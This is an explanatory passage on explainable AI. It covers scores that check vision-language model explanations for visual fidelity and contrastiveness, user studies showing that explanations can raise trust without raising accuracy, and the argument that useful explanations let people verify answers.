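Blind people increasingly use VLMs to answer questions about photos, but they can't check a written explanation against the picture. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) introduces two scores to accompany such explanations.

Visual fidelity measures whether the explanation accurately describes the image. A language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about visual details, and a second VLM with access to the image answers them. The score is the share of details the second VLM confirms.

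Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives. A program removes any mention of the possible answers from the explanation, and another model estimates how strongly the remaining text $E$ implies each answer. If $a_0$ is the VLM's answer and the sum runs over all the options, then

$$S_{\text{contrast}} = \frac{P(E \text{ implies } a_0)}{\sum_j P(E \text{ implies } a_j)}$$

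In the paper's example, a VLM answers that a photo was taken at noon and cites a clock and the position of the shadows. The answer is wrong, though the explanation sounds convincing. The checking model confirms only half of the details, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation implies "noon" with a probability of 0.98 but also "afternoon" with 0.72, because it never gives the time on the clock. Contrastiveness is therefore about 0.98 / 1.71 = 0.57, and the product of the two scores is 0.29.

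The researchers tested the scores on sighted people without showing them the images. Participants read a question, the VLM's answer and its explanation, and judged whether the answer was correct. On a set of everyday questions, also showing them the product of the scores raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with the explanation alone, excluding cases where they answered "unsure". The rate at which they believed wrong answers fell by 15.4 points, and the rate at which they rejected correct ones fell by 5.3. Results on questions that blind people had asked about their own photos showed a similar trend.

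The scores reduced misplaced reliance, but neither measures faithfulness, because neither tests what the VLM's answer depended on. People also didn't seem to use the scores to understand the VLM. When He and colleagues showed the same number under the wrong name, or simply as the AI's confidence in the explanation, it helped about as much. The benefit depended more on how closely the number tracked the chance that the answer was correct. In effect, participants benefited from a second model's estimate of whether the answer was correct.

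### Trust without accuracy

Several studies in Müller's review found that maps made people agree with an AI more often without making their decisions more accurate. In one, people with maps agreed more with the AI's uncertain predictions and less with its confident ones. Better-looking maps don't necessarily solve this. In another study, maps that highlighted sensible regions led people to accept predictions whether or not they were correct.

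People also value explanations enough to give up accuracy for them. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 for high-risk uses such as driving. If the explanations don't help people catch errors, this preference could lead them to choose the model that makes more mistakes. Participants also rated their understanding of the explanations slightly lower after learning how they had done on the task.

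Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the answer. This fits the ImageNet results of Nguyen and colleagues. If the classifier labels a bird a lorikeet, three photos of lorikeets let a person check whether the bird looks like one. A saliency map highlighting the bird's head doesn't, because the head is a sensible place to look for almost any species. Similar photos help less when a person can't tell similar breeds apart.

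By this standard, an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Someone who wants to identify a grebe can check a sentence about its red eye against the photo and a field guide, even if the classifier relied on the lake. But someone deciding whether to use the classifier on photos taken away from water needs to know that it relied on the lake, and comparing the sentence with the bird won't reveal that.
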